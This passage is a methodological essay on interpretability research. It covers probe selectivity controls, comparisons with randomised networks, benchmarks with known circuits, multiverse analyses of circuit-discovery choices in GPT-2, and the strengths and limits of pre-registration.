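In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) filtered attention heads instead of data. They gave five language models a short record containing a website's name and IP address (its numerical address on the internet) and asked for one of the two. They used ablation and patching to choose 20 heads in each model that seemed to retrieve the answer. They then discarded heads that also responded to networking vocabulary alone, which left one to nine per model.

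They trained detectors on the activations of these heads to recognise when a model is retrieving network information. The filter seemed useless on held-out prompts. The detectors ranked every retrieval prompt above every non-retrieval prompt with or without it, and their accuracy with and without the filter differed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The researchers then gave the models the retrieval question without a record, so there was nothing to retrieve. The detectors built from all 20 heads still flagged every prompt in all five models. The detectors built from the filtered heads flagged none in the three Qwen models, but still flagged every prompt in the two Gemma models.

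The held-out prompts couldn't reveal this problem because they had the same coincidental pattern as the training prompts. In both sets, every question that asked for a name or address came with a record, and no other question used that wording. A detector could therefore score perfectly just by recognising the question. Adding more held-out prompts of the same kind would only have made the perfect score seem more reliable.

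Kadir and colleagues also tested the detectors, without retraining, on 500 records from another source and 500 trivia questions. All five detectors detected every record. This is good evidence that they work on unfamiliar records, but the trivia questions contained neither a record nor the retrieval wording, so a detector could again succeed by detecting the wording alone. In a small test with more natural prompts, the detectors correctly gave a negative result in only 12 of 25 cases without network information.

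### Equal tuning and nested splits

Both sides of a comparison need the same number of tries, as the earlier example of 20 probe configurations showed, and a range of values that suits both. The comparison is still unfair if a researcher tries only learning rates that are close to the best value for the trained network and far from the best value for the control.

Unequal tuning can strengthen a negative result if the losing method received more of it. Karvonen and colleagues varied the settings of their three tools, rewrote the prompts by hand, and had another language model optimise both overnight. In the published tests of Gemma with different settings, the tools changed the score by −0.012 to +0.004, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers ran these tests on the final evaluation claims, which would normally be a mistake but here gave the tools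 a further advantage. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the tools' failure.

Even with an equal search, researchers need to measure accuracy on data they didn't use for tuning. A *nested split* lets them do this and still test on every prompt. Suppose a researcher divides 1,000 prompts into five parts of 200. She sets one part aside and uses the other 800 prompts to choose among 20 configurations of a probe. She trains each configuration four times on 600 of these prompts and scores it on the remaining 200, with a different 200 each time. She then retrains the best one on all 800 and tests it on the part she set aside. After she repeats the process for the other four parts, every prompt has a test result from a configuration chosen without using that prompt.

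This takes 5 × (20 × 4 + 1) = 405 training runs, which require little compute for small probes but a lot for large networks. The method works only if she makes every data-dependent choice within the 800 prompts. If she first uses all 1,000 to find the best layer, she repeats the mistake that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found in brain-scanning studies. Closely related items, like the reflected and rotated Sokoban levels, should stay in the same part.

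Nested splits protect against luck, but not against a pattern that exists only in one dataset. To check for such a pattern, researchers can fix their parameters in one setting and test them in another. Von Oswald and colleagues did this when they kept gradient descent's step size fixed while changing the size of the inputs. Kadir and colleagues did it with detectors that read a single number from one attention head. In the model Qwen3.5-9B, the best detector ranked the original prompts perfectly, with a score of 1.000, but it scored 0.285 on trivia questions and records from another source, which is much worse than guessing.

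The researchers chose that number using some of the data they also used to measure the detector's accuracy. They chose it by its effect on the model's answers, not by how well it separated the prompts, so this overlap probably isn't the main problem. More likely, the number depends on something that changes between the two datasets. Detectors that read whole heads scored at least 0.971 on the new data in all five models.

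### Random labels for probes

Jin and Rinard used false labels to check how much a probe can learn without help from the network. Hewitt and Liang had earlier proposed a similar check with random labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a verb. These labels are unrelated to anything the network learned in training, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

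Suppose a test text has 1,000 words, 900 of which also occur in the training text. A probe that only memorises each word's most common label might get 855 of these 900 right, because most words nearly always have the same label. If it labels the other 100 "noun" and is right 30 times, its accuracy is 88.5%, even though it uses no grammatical information from the network. When each word is instead given a fixed random label, the probe gets all 900 familiar words right and perhaps 5 of the others, for an accuracy of 90.5%. Its selectivity, which is the first accuracy minus the second, is −2 points. A probe that reads grammatical information but can hardly memorise might score 95% on the real labels and 30% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 65 points.

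In the real experiment, the probes read the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

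Accuracy on the real labels varies by only half a point, while selectivity varies by almost 29. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, didn't help here, but a smaller hidden layer and training on fewer sentences did. Hewitt and Liang picked the restricted probes by their selectivity and reported the results on the same data. This is slightly circular, but a rise in selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 is too large to be luck.

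These results also show that selectivity depends on both the network and the probe's settings. Researchers can get a high or a low figure from the same activations, so they should compare selectivity between layers or networks only when the probes have the same settings. They also need to justify the kind of probe they use. Ivanova and colleagues point out that researchers often use linear probes to approximate what information the next layer can use, although most layers in language models also do nonlinear computations.

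Two papers question the use of random labels as a control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. The best strategy is therefore pure memorisation, which may make the task too unlike real language for a fair comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that got 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective method tested, although other results in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Activations usually reveal which word the network is reading, which is most of what the probe needs to predict that word's random label.

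Another approach is to measure how compactly one can encode the labels using the activations. This measure reflects both how accurately a probe predicts the labels and how hard they are to extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) claims that this method doesn't need the tuning that selectivity requires.

Control labels can also test for shortcuts other than memorising words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the success and failure labels among activations from the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The real probes scored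 higher than the control probes by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. But the control probes reused the penalty chosen for the real ones, so part of the gap may come from unequal tuning.

### Comparing with untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained network, which received ELMo's word representations but processed them with random weights. A linear probe was almost as accurate on this network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (20.6 compared with 31.4). This suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words in the trained layer, although accuracy alone makes that layer seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

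*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with untrained networks into a statistical test. Researchers run the same analysis on B networks with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

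The paper applies the test to the language model BERT. Probes for whether a film review is positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. BERT may still represent sentiment better than a random network, since 1,000 sentences may be too few to detect a modest difference, but the result shows that doing better than guessing is very weak evidence. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomised copies. The paper warns that the other layers still contain this information, much of which is available from the words themselves.

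The conclusions that a randomised network supports depend on which weights the researchers randomise. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The control kept the model's trained word representations and randomised only the layers after them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and passing them through the random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically very clear in the final layers, but the word representations already accounted for most of what the probes could predict. Since those representations also come from training, the experiment measures what the later layers add rather than the full effect of training.

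The original dead-salmon result came from testing many parts of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and researchers who test many layers can make the same mistake. With 12 layers, a simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 12, and the test then needs at least 239 random networks to reach it. Comparing the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random one needs fewer random networks and searches the same number of layers in each. Similarly, a researcher who picks the best of 360 attention heads in the trained network should pick the best of 360 in every random network.

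Filters are harder to apply to an untrained network. It solves hardly any chess puzzles, so keeping only the ones it solves would leave almost no data. Researchers can instead use the puzzles the trained network solved for both networks. This tests whether the later moves in those puzzles are easy to read from any network, but not how selecting a network's own successes changes the result.

### Rival algorithms that training can also produce

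A trained network can score higher than an untrained one because it has learned a different algorithm from the one researchers are looking for. If a network adds by looking up stored answers, a probe for the sum will succeed on it and fail on an untrained network. To rule this out, researchers can look for the characteristic errors of column addition, or run their analysis on a trained network known to use a lookup table.

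*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks a low bar for this reason. Its more serious objection is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements equally well. Suppose either of two attention heads is enough for a network to produce the right answer. A researcher who keeps the first head and ablates the second still gets the right answer, and concludes that the first head is the mechanism. Another researcher does the reverse and concludes that it is the second. Collecting more data of the same kind can't settle their disagreement. Ablating only the first head would help, because the network would still produce the right answer, which shows that this head isn't the whole mechanism.

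### Networks built to contain a known algorithm

Researchers can check their methods directly on networks whose algorithm they already know. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers for this purpose. Each is based on a program in RASP, a language whose operations match those of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into weights. Compiled weights look unlike those of ordinary networks, so *InterpBench* trains a new transformer to follow the same steps with the same components. The training penalises any contribution from components outside the intended circuit. The new transformer has more natural weights, but its circuit is still known.

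Researchers can use these networks to test circuit-finding methods against a known answer. *InterpBench* reports that ACDC, a popular method, identified the true circuits substantially better than Subnetwork Probing but was statistically indistinguishable from a third method. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses the networks to test whether an AI agent, given the circuit, can work out what each component does.

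Researchers can also use networks whose algorithms are known to measure how often a whole procedure, including its filters and tuning, gives the wrong answer. Suppose a researcher runs her procedure on 20 networks that contain an algorithm and 20 that solve the same task in another way. It reports the algorithm in 18 of the first group and 6 of the second, so it detects 90% of true cases and wrongly reports the algorithm in 30% of the others. If one in ten of the networks she goes on to study uses the algorithm, a positive result will be right only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 25% of the time. If she adjusts the procedure to improve these figures, she will need new networks with known algorithms to retest it.

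Such error rates may not carry over to large language models. The InterpBench networks are very small, and each contains a single algorithm, while a language model does many things at once. The InterpBench paper argues that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on large ones. This is plausible, but a method that succeeds on simple networks may still fail on large ones. The training that gives each network its known algorithm also suppresses the backup routes and half-learned shortcuts that ordinary training can leave behind and that make real networks hard to interpret.

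Building the benchmark can also involve a filter. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applies the same training method to 30 more programs and keeps only the 8 networks that pass a check of whether they reproduce the intended computation. The check is necessary because the other 22 would not be reliable answers to test against, but it limits this kind of benchmark to algorithms that the training method can install. The method being tested may have a lower error rate on those algorithms than on the ones that were too hard to include.

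## How often does a conclusion survive other reasonable choices?

Most controls test one choice at a time, but a result that survives each change on its own may still disappear when two choices change together. A *multiverse analysis* runs a study under every combination of a set of defensible choices and reports all the results. For example, three defensible thresholds for a filter, two kinds of ablation and two metrics would give 12 analyses.

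The method comes from psychology. In *False-positive psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulations and two experiments to show that false positives increase greatly when researchers have flexibility in how they collect, analyse and report data. In many cases, a researcher is more likely to find false evidence of an effect than to correctly find that there is none. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed a remedy in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They point out that the same raw data can produce many data sets, depending on what researchers exclude and how they code the rest.

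*Increasing transparency through a multiverse analysis (and a few other things)*, a 2019 set of slides by Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues, includes the example of a finding that women's religiosity depends on a combination of fertility and relationship status. The p-value was 0.012, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong in about one in 80 studies. But the researchers calculated it from only one of the data sets they could have built from the same answers.

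A *specification* is one complete combination of choices. A *specification curve*, introduced by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson in 2020, plots the results of all specifications in order, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. Readers can immediately see if every positive result depends on the same metric. FORRT's glossary entry *Multiverse analysis* distinguishes that method from specification curves by its graphs, which are usually a histogram and a grid of tiles.

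The share of specifications that support a conclusion depends on which options the researchers included, so a share of 90% doesn't mean the conclusion is 90% likely to be true. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, note that such choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. A researcher could raise the share by adding several similar options that favour the conclusion. One way to reduce this risk is to ask many researchers which options are reasonable, as *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* (2025) proposes.

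### The flip rate

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applies the method to circuits. The main measure is the *flip rate*, the chance that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different conclusions:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of specifications, n is the number that lead to a particular conclusion, and the sum runs over all conclusions. Suppose that the 12 analyses above try to locate a behaviour in a network:

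| Invented example | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Metric B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The flip rate is 1 − (4 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 6 × 5) / (12 × 11) = 67%. Among the 30 pairs of analyses that use the same metric, 16 disagree, so the flip rate falls to 53%. The choice of metric therefore explains some but not most of the disagreement.

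### One task under 15,840 specifications

Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would describe the same system the same way in the technical documents that the EU's AI Act requires. The system is GPT-2 small, an early language model, performing *indirect object identification*, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

The study treats the model as a graph with 32,491 connections, or *edges*, between its components. A discovery method scores the edges by their importance to the task, and a threshold rule decides how many belong to the circuit. The analysts can differ in seven ways:

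| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to score the edges | 7 |
| Type of ablation | 7 |
| Altered prompts that the ablation draws on | 4, for five of the seven types |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold for the circuit's size | 3 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Mahale's plan paired each of five types of ablation with four sets of altered prompts and included two types that need no altered prompts, which makes 22 combinations. The full plan had 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. Every option came from published software, and Mahale pre-registered the plan. Every run with one of the seven objectives crashed, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

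A fixed program turned each circuit into a standard claim. The main version has nine possible claims, which combine where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) with its size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All specifications | 73.2% |
| Only pairs with the same metric | 59.4% |
| Claim mentions only the layers | 57.3% |
| Claim mentions only the layers, and both circuits have the same size | 27.1% |

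Mahale had set a limit of 20% in advance, and even the lowest of these figures exceeds it. Fixing the metric reduced the flip rate by 13.8 percentage points, while fixing any other single choice reduced it by about 3 points at most. Fixing the random seed reduced it by 0.1 points, so the disagreement has little to do with which prompts the analysts sampled.

### Very large and very small circuits

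The two most common claims were "early layers, distributed" (41.1%) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). Mahale says they contradict each other, but the published counts suggest they mostly describe circuits of very different sizes. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, which must be "early layers, distributed" because no other claim is common enough to include them all. These circuits make up 87% of that claim's total. Most of the "late layers, sparse" circuits probably have just ten edges.

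A ten-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can agree, because discovery methods of this kind rank the edges and keep the top ones. The ten edges may be the first ten of the 10,000. They may still be unrepresentative of the larger circuit, just as a country's ten largest companies can all be in the capital even if most of its 10,000 largest are elsewhere.

The smallest circuits, which have ten edges, were also right only about 51% of the time. That is no better than guessing if a circuit only has to score the right name above the wrong one. Few analysts would present such a circuit as an explanation, yet ten-edge circuits make up 2,492 of the 7,561. If they all count as sparse, as seems likely, removing them would reduce the flip rate from 73% to about 59%.

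Holding size fixed therefore makes the comparison fairer, but the result still averages over very different cases. The next table gives flip rates for five of the ten circuit sizes, alongside the rates for circuits that Mahale drew at random.

| Edges | Specifications | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
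| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

At the two largest sizes, the discovered circuits always lead to the same conclusion about the layers. Excluding those sizes raises the average rate of disagreement to about 45%. So analysts who agree on a circuit size small enough to be informative would still disagree about the layers almost half the time.

Discovered circuits look less stable than random ones when all sizes are pooled (flip rates of 73.2% and 67.7%), but more stable when circuits of the same size are compared (27.5% and 42.3%). Mahale relies on the same-size comparison, but from 500 to 2,000 edges random circuits are more stable, because a large random circuit touches almost every component and so always produces the same claim. A flip rate can therefore be low merely because the claim is insensitive to the circuit.

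### The study's own filter and categories

Mahale's threshold rule is itself a filter. It discarded 52.3% of the specifications, and the share depended heavily on the metric:

| Metric | What it measures | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The harm done by removing the circuit | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | The change in the probabilities of all possible next words | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | The gap between the scores of the two names | 67.9% |
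| Sufficiency | How well the circuit works alone | 77.9% |

As a result, comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the claims instead of 25%. It also accounts for about 77% of the pairs in the comparison that holds the metric fixed, so the 59.4% mostly reflects disagreement between analysts who both use comprehensiveness. Mahale disclosed the imbalance before the main run and didn't adjust the rule afterwards.

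The flip rate also excludes cases in which only one analyst finds a circuit, which would happen in about half of random pairs drawn from the 15,840 specifications. Counting them as disagreements would make the evidence look less stable, while a rule that gave every analyst a circuit might make it look more or less stable.

The flip rate depends more on the number of categories than on their exact boundaries. Moving the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed circuits gave flip rates from 70% to 77%. The simplest statement, with two possible versions, flipped in 39.5% of pairs, while the most detailed, with 12, flipped in 76.8%. With k equally common claims, the flip rate approaches 1 − 1/k, or 89% for nine claims, so flip rates from studies with different numbers of categories aren't directly comparable.

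The study is a single-author preprint that tests one small model on one task. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on another model but had not run it when the paper appeared. The study also measures where a behaviour is located, not whether the network has learned a named algorithm, so the 73.2% is not the rate at which claims of learned algorithms fail. One analyst could locate the behaviour in early layers and another in late ones, while both believe that the model finds the repeated name and outputs the other name.

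### Choices that change the question

Mahale's software comes from an earlier study of the same task, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), which retested a well-known circuit. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it preserved 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. Ablating individual edges outside the circuit, instead of whole components, raised the median percentage preserved to well over 100%. Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of an average over many prompts, lowered the percentage.

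Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the result. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit scores it 2 points above on both. If we average the gaps first, the circuit preserves 2 / 2.5 = 80% of the full model's gap. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, it preserves (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%.

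Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Setting activations to zero destroys all the information they carry, including that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with an average over similar prompts preserves what those prompts have in common. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zeros for finding a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and averages for finding one that only chooses which name. Two analysts could find different circuits and both be right, because each circuit does a different task.

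They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing the edge's activations with those from another prompt therefore changes nothing, but setting them to zero breaks the program, so the edge counts as part of the circuit only under the second test.

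Three circuit discovery methods that swap activations between prompts had seemed to make mistakes when other researchers graded them against reference circuits based on zero ablation. Miller and colleagues had all three methods score edges, and used the same kind of ablation for the methods and the reference circuits. Each method then recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

### Several algorithms that fit one network

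Analysts can disagree even when they ask the same question and make no mistakes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers 1 if either is true. The two algorithms give the same answers but have different intermediate steps.

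The researchers looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's steps. They counted a match as perfect only if changing the neurons always changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they searched for circuits first, they found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest. These parts had an average of about 536 valid interpretations as sets of logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total.

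This is *non-identifiability*, which means that the standards for a valid explanation don't single out one explanation. An analysis is unstable, by contrast, if repeating the same procedure on new samples gives different answers. More data can help with instability but not with non-identifiability, as in the earlier example of the two attention heads. Researchers would need a stricter test, such as one that also accounts for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out.

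Nobody knows how far this result applies to language models. The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, which suggests that large networks have even more. But training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because each part then had more to do. Language also constrains an explanation much more than XOR does, because XOR has only four combinations of inputs.

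Méloux and colleagues note that having several valid explanations may be acceptable if researchers only want to predict or control a network. But it is a problem for claims like "this network runs gradient descent", which are meant to rule out other procedures.

### Can different circuits do the same computation?

The main objection to Mahale's study is that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a list of random words. The researchers made a separate list for each of four levels of word frequency, plus a mixed list, and extracted three circuits for each model and list, 75 in total.

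Part of the variation was instability. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits extracted from the same kind of list, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the lists used to extract the others. Circuits for different word frequencies overlapped slightly less, but edges found for only one frequency improved accuracy on the other lists 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, swapping activations between lists of rare and common words also left the computation almost intact.

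To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first symbol. Ablations had already confirmed that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. In these six, the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests therefore detected a real difference, which makes it much more likely that the copying circuits really do the same computation.

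Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits aren't interchangeable, because they get different prompts right. Mahale supports this with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the circuits' accuracies would produce by chance. For example, two circuits that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated errors will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of prompts, and their kappa will be zero. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.015. Even among circuits of the same size, kappa never exceeded 0.047.

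This reply is weaker than it seems, because the copying circuits may also have a kappa close to zero. In the four larger models, the circuits were right on 88% to 96% of prompts on average. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts, which is close to the 78% to 93% that Bayat Makou and colleagues report. Two circuits can apparently do the same computation and still fail on different prompts, perhaps because ablating the rest of the network disturbs each differently.

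The two studies also vary different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the ablation and threshold fixed within each model. Mahale also changed the ablation, which can change what a circuit has to explain. A better test would take GPT-2 circuits of similar size and accuracy that support opposite claims, and check whether adding the edges unique to one improves the other under the same ablation.

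## What can pre-registration and fuller reporting achieve?

A multiverse analysis can show that a result depends on the choice of metric, but not whether the researchers chose their metric before or after seeing the results. *Pre-registration* is meant to settle this by having researchers publicly record their hypotheses, analysis plan and rules for which data to keep before they see the results. Mahale did this for the grid of circuit analyses.

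The order matters because a few flexible choices can together greatly increase false positives. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, combining a handful of options, such as switching between two outcome measures or dropping one of three conditions, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%. Researchers who have registered one outcome measure and all three conditions can still switch measures or drop a condition, but readers can see that they did.

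Binney, Smith and colleagues, in *Practical Routes to Preregistration*, describe several ways to register a study. The easiest is to upload a time-stamped plan to a repository such as the Open Science Framework, where nobody reviews its quality. Researchers may depart from the plan if they report and explain the change. The strictest is a *registered report*. A journal reviews the introduction and methods before the study begins and, if it accepts them, commits in principle to publishing the study whatever the results. Reviewers can therefore object to a bad filter or a missing control while there is still time to fix it, and a negative result is more likely to be published. Ordinary pre-registration includes no promise to publish, but readers can still use a public plan to notice that results never appeared.

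Registered reports take more time and allow less flexibility. Binney and colleagues checked 62 registered reports that the journal *Cortex* accepted between 2018 and 2022. Only one studied neuropsychological patients, compared with almost half of the journal's ordinary research articles in 2022. Such patients are hard to recruit. Interpretability researchers have the opposite problem, because they can download many of the networks they study and test them before writing a plan.

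### A plan in two stages

Probes are predictive models, so the rules for such models apply to them almost directly. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes registering such studies in two stages. Before training any model, researchers record the question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, the filters, the metric, the baselines and how they will split the data. They may check for missing values first, but may not examine how the inputs relate to the outcome. After tuning the model, and before opening the test data, they record the final method, its settings, the computing budget and any departures from the first plan.

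The first stage is needed because researchers can make a problem look easy by how they define it, even if they never misuse the test data. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how widely people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts do, but a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variance. Researchers who tried both could publish only the first.

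Hofman and colleagues tried the template with six PhD students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students had to be reminded to commit to a choice, and the researchers think some would otherwise have tried two versions of the problem and kept the better one. One student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the plan. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test result, half of the students described going back to the test data, which the template is supposed to prevent.

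This is a useful test of whether people can follow the template, but without a comparison group, it can't show that the template makes results more accurate. The students' answers also suggest that filling in a form doesn't by itself teach people why they should use test data only once.

Most of the template applies to probing studies. The first plan would fix the property, the filters, the metric and the controls, and the second would fix the layer and the probe's settings. Researchers who intervene on a network would also need to specify the type of ablation, the source of the replacement activations and the size of the control intervention. If they compare the network with a reference algorithm, they should state which of the algorithm's parameters they may refit in each setting. The template also has no question about how thoroughly researchers will tune the baselines, which matters a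 great deal for probes.

### When another experiment costs almost nothing

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes a similar proposal for behavioural experiments that use language models as participants. Researchers would register the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings and the rule for handling refusals. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. If they want to adjust the design after a pilot, they would register the rule for doing so, such as using harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%.

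To show how much freedom researchers have, Vaccaro tested whether language models show *anchoring*, the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. The test covered 2,430 specifications, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The measured effect ranged from below zero to above 1, compared with a typical 0.3 to 0.6 for people. A researcher could therefore pick specifications that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

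The range probably exaggerates the problem. Each specification uses one question, whereas a real study would usually average over several. Some of the variation may also come from real differences between models, which wouldn't make an accurate report on one model wrong.

Horton and colleagues doubt that pre-registration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because researchers can easily try many versions and report one. I think both sides have a point. When experiments are cheap, other people can easily test a published result on new prompts, whereas they can rarely retest the result of a clinical trial. But rerunning the published code doesn't show how many other versions the researchers tried first.

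The same is true of most probing and patching experiments, so disclosing earlier attempts may be the most useful part of the proposal for interpretability. It would have helped readers of the chess paper, since only the forum post mentioned the noisy results that came before the weak-network filter.

### Exploration, public models and vague plans

One objection to pre-registration is that researchers usually find their hypotheses by exploring. For example, nobody could have registered a test for the Pizza algorithm before someone had thought of it. Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art*, a blog post by supporters of pre-registration, replies that researchers may explore freely if they label the work as exploratory and then test the resulting idea on new data under a fixed plan. New data are needed because testing an idea on the data that suggested it would be circular.

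The post also describes a way to keep some flexibility without new data. In one project, the person who built the model received data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could choose a suitable model but couldn't steer it towards a desired result. A researcher using a probe could likewise shuffle the labels while she writes her code and checks that the filters leave enough data.

Labeling each analysis separately is more informative than calling a whole study pre-registered, and the labels can be more specific than "exploratory" and "confirmatory". *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of intermediate values in language models, has a table that classifies each analysis. Some analyses were pre-registered. The researchers thought of others late but wrote down how they would interpret the results before seeing them. Others had a decision rule in the code but no registered plan, and pilots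 had no rule.

Public models raise another difficulty, because researchers may have examined them before filing a plan. Researchers can at least disclose what they already know. The registration for *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) states that one model's accuracy on two benchmarks was already known. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) acknowledges that its third study was planned after the results of the first two were known. That plan is in a private repository, so readers can't check its date. Even in a public code repository, the person who saves a file can usually set the recorded date, so an independent registry provides better evidence of when a plan was filed.

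A stronger safeguard is to test on data that didn't exist when the researchers filed the plan. They could use chess puzzles published after that date, or generate prompts from a random number that a public lottery draws later. Even researchers who knew the model very well would not know its results on those items when they filed the plan.

Plans can also be too vague to restrict anyone. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, a 2026 critique by Maziarz, cites a comparison of 300 psychology papers with their registered plans. The plans often lacked methodological details, and the papers often departed from them without disclosure. Another study found that about half of the registered psychology experiments it examined did not report all their planned hypotheses. A plan that says "we will keep puzzles on which this weak network gives the best move a probability of at most 10%"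 fixes the filter in a way that "we will use difficult puzzles" does not. Registering the analysis code as well would remove most of the remaining ambiguity.

### Choosing a favourable plan in advance

Maziarz's main objection to pre-registration would apply even if every plan were complete and every researcher followed it. Journals reward new results, and results often depend on small decisions about design and analysis. Different teams can therefore register different designs hoping to contradict earlier work, and the literature will accumulate careful studies with conflicting results. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". Even without such incentives, if 20 teams test for an effect that doesn't exist, about one can be expected to get a false positive at the usual 5% significance level.

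Interpretability researchers could easily pre-register a method that they already expect to give favourable results. Miller and colleagues found that the same circuit looks more or less faithful depending on the type of ablation. A researcher who knows this can register the favourable type before running any experiments. Pre-registration stops her from choosing the type after she sees her own results, but she can still base the choice on what she already knows about the methods.

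This is a good argument against relying on pre-registration alone, but it gives little reason to stop using it. Maziarz accepts that pre-registration can make individual results more credible, and doesn't show how common pre-hacking is. One remedy, which Vaccaro recommends, is to register several defensible designs together and report all the results. Maziarz also lists multiverse methods among the alternatives.

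### Explore, lock the plan, then confirm

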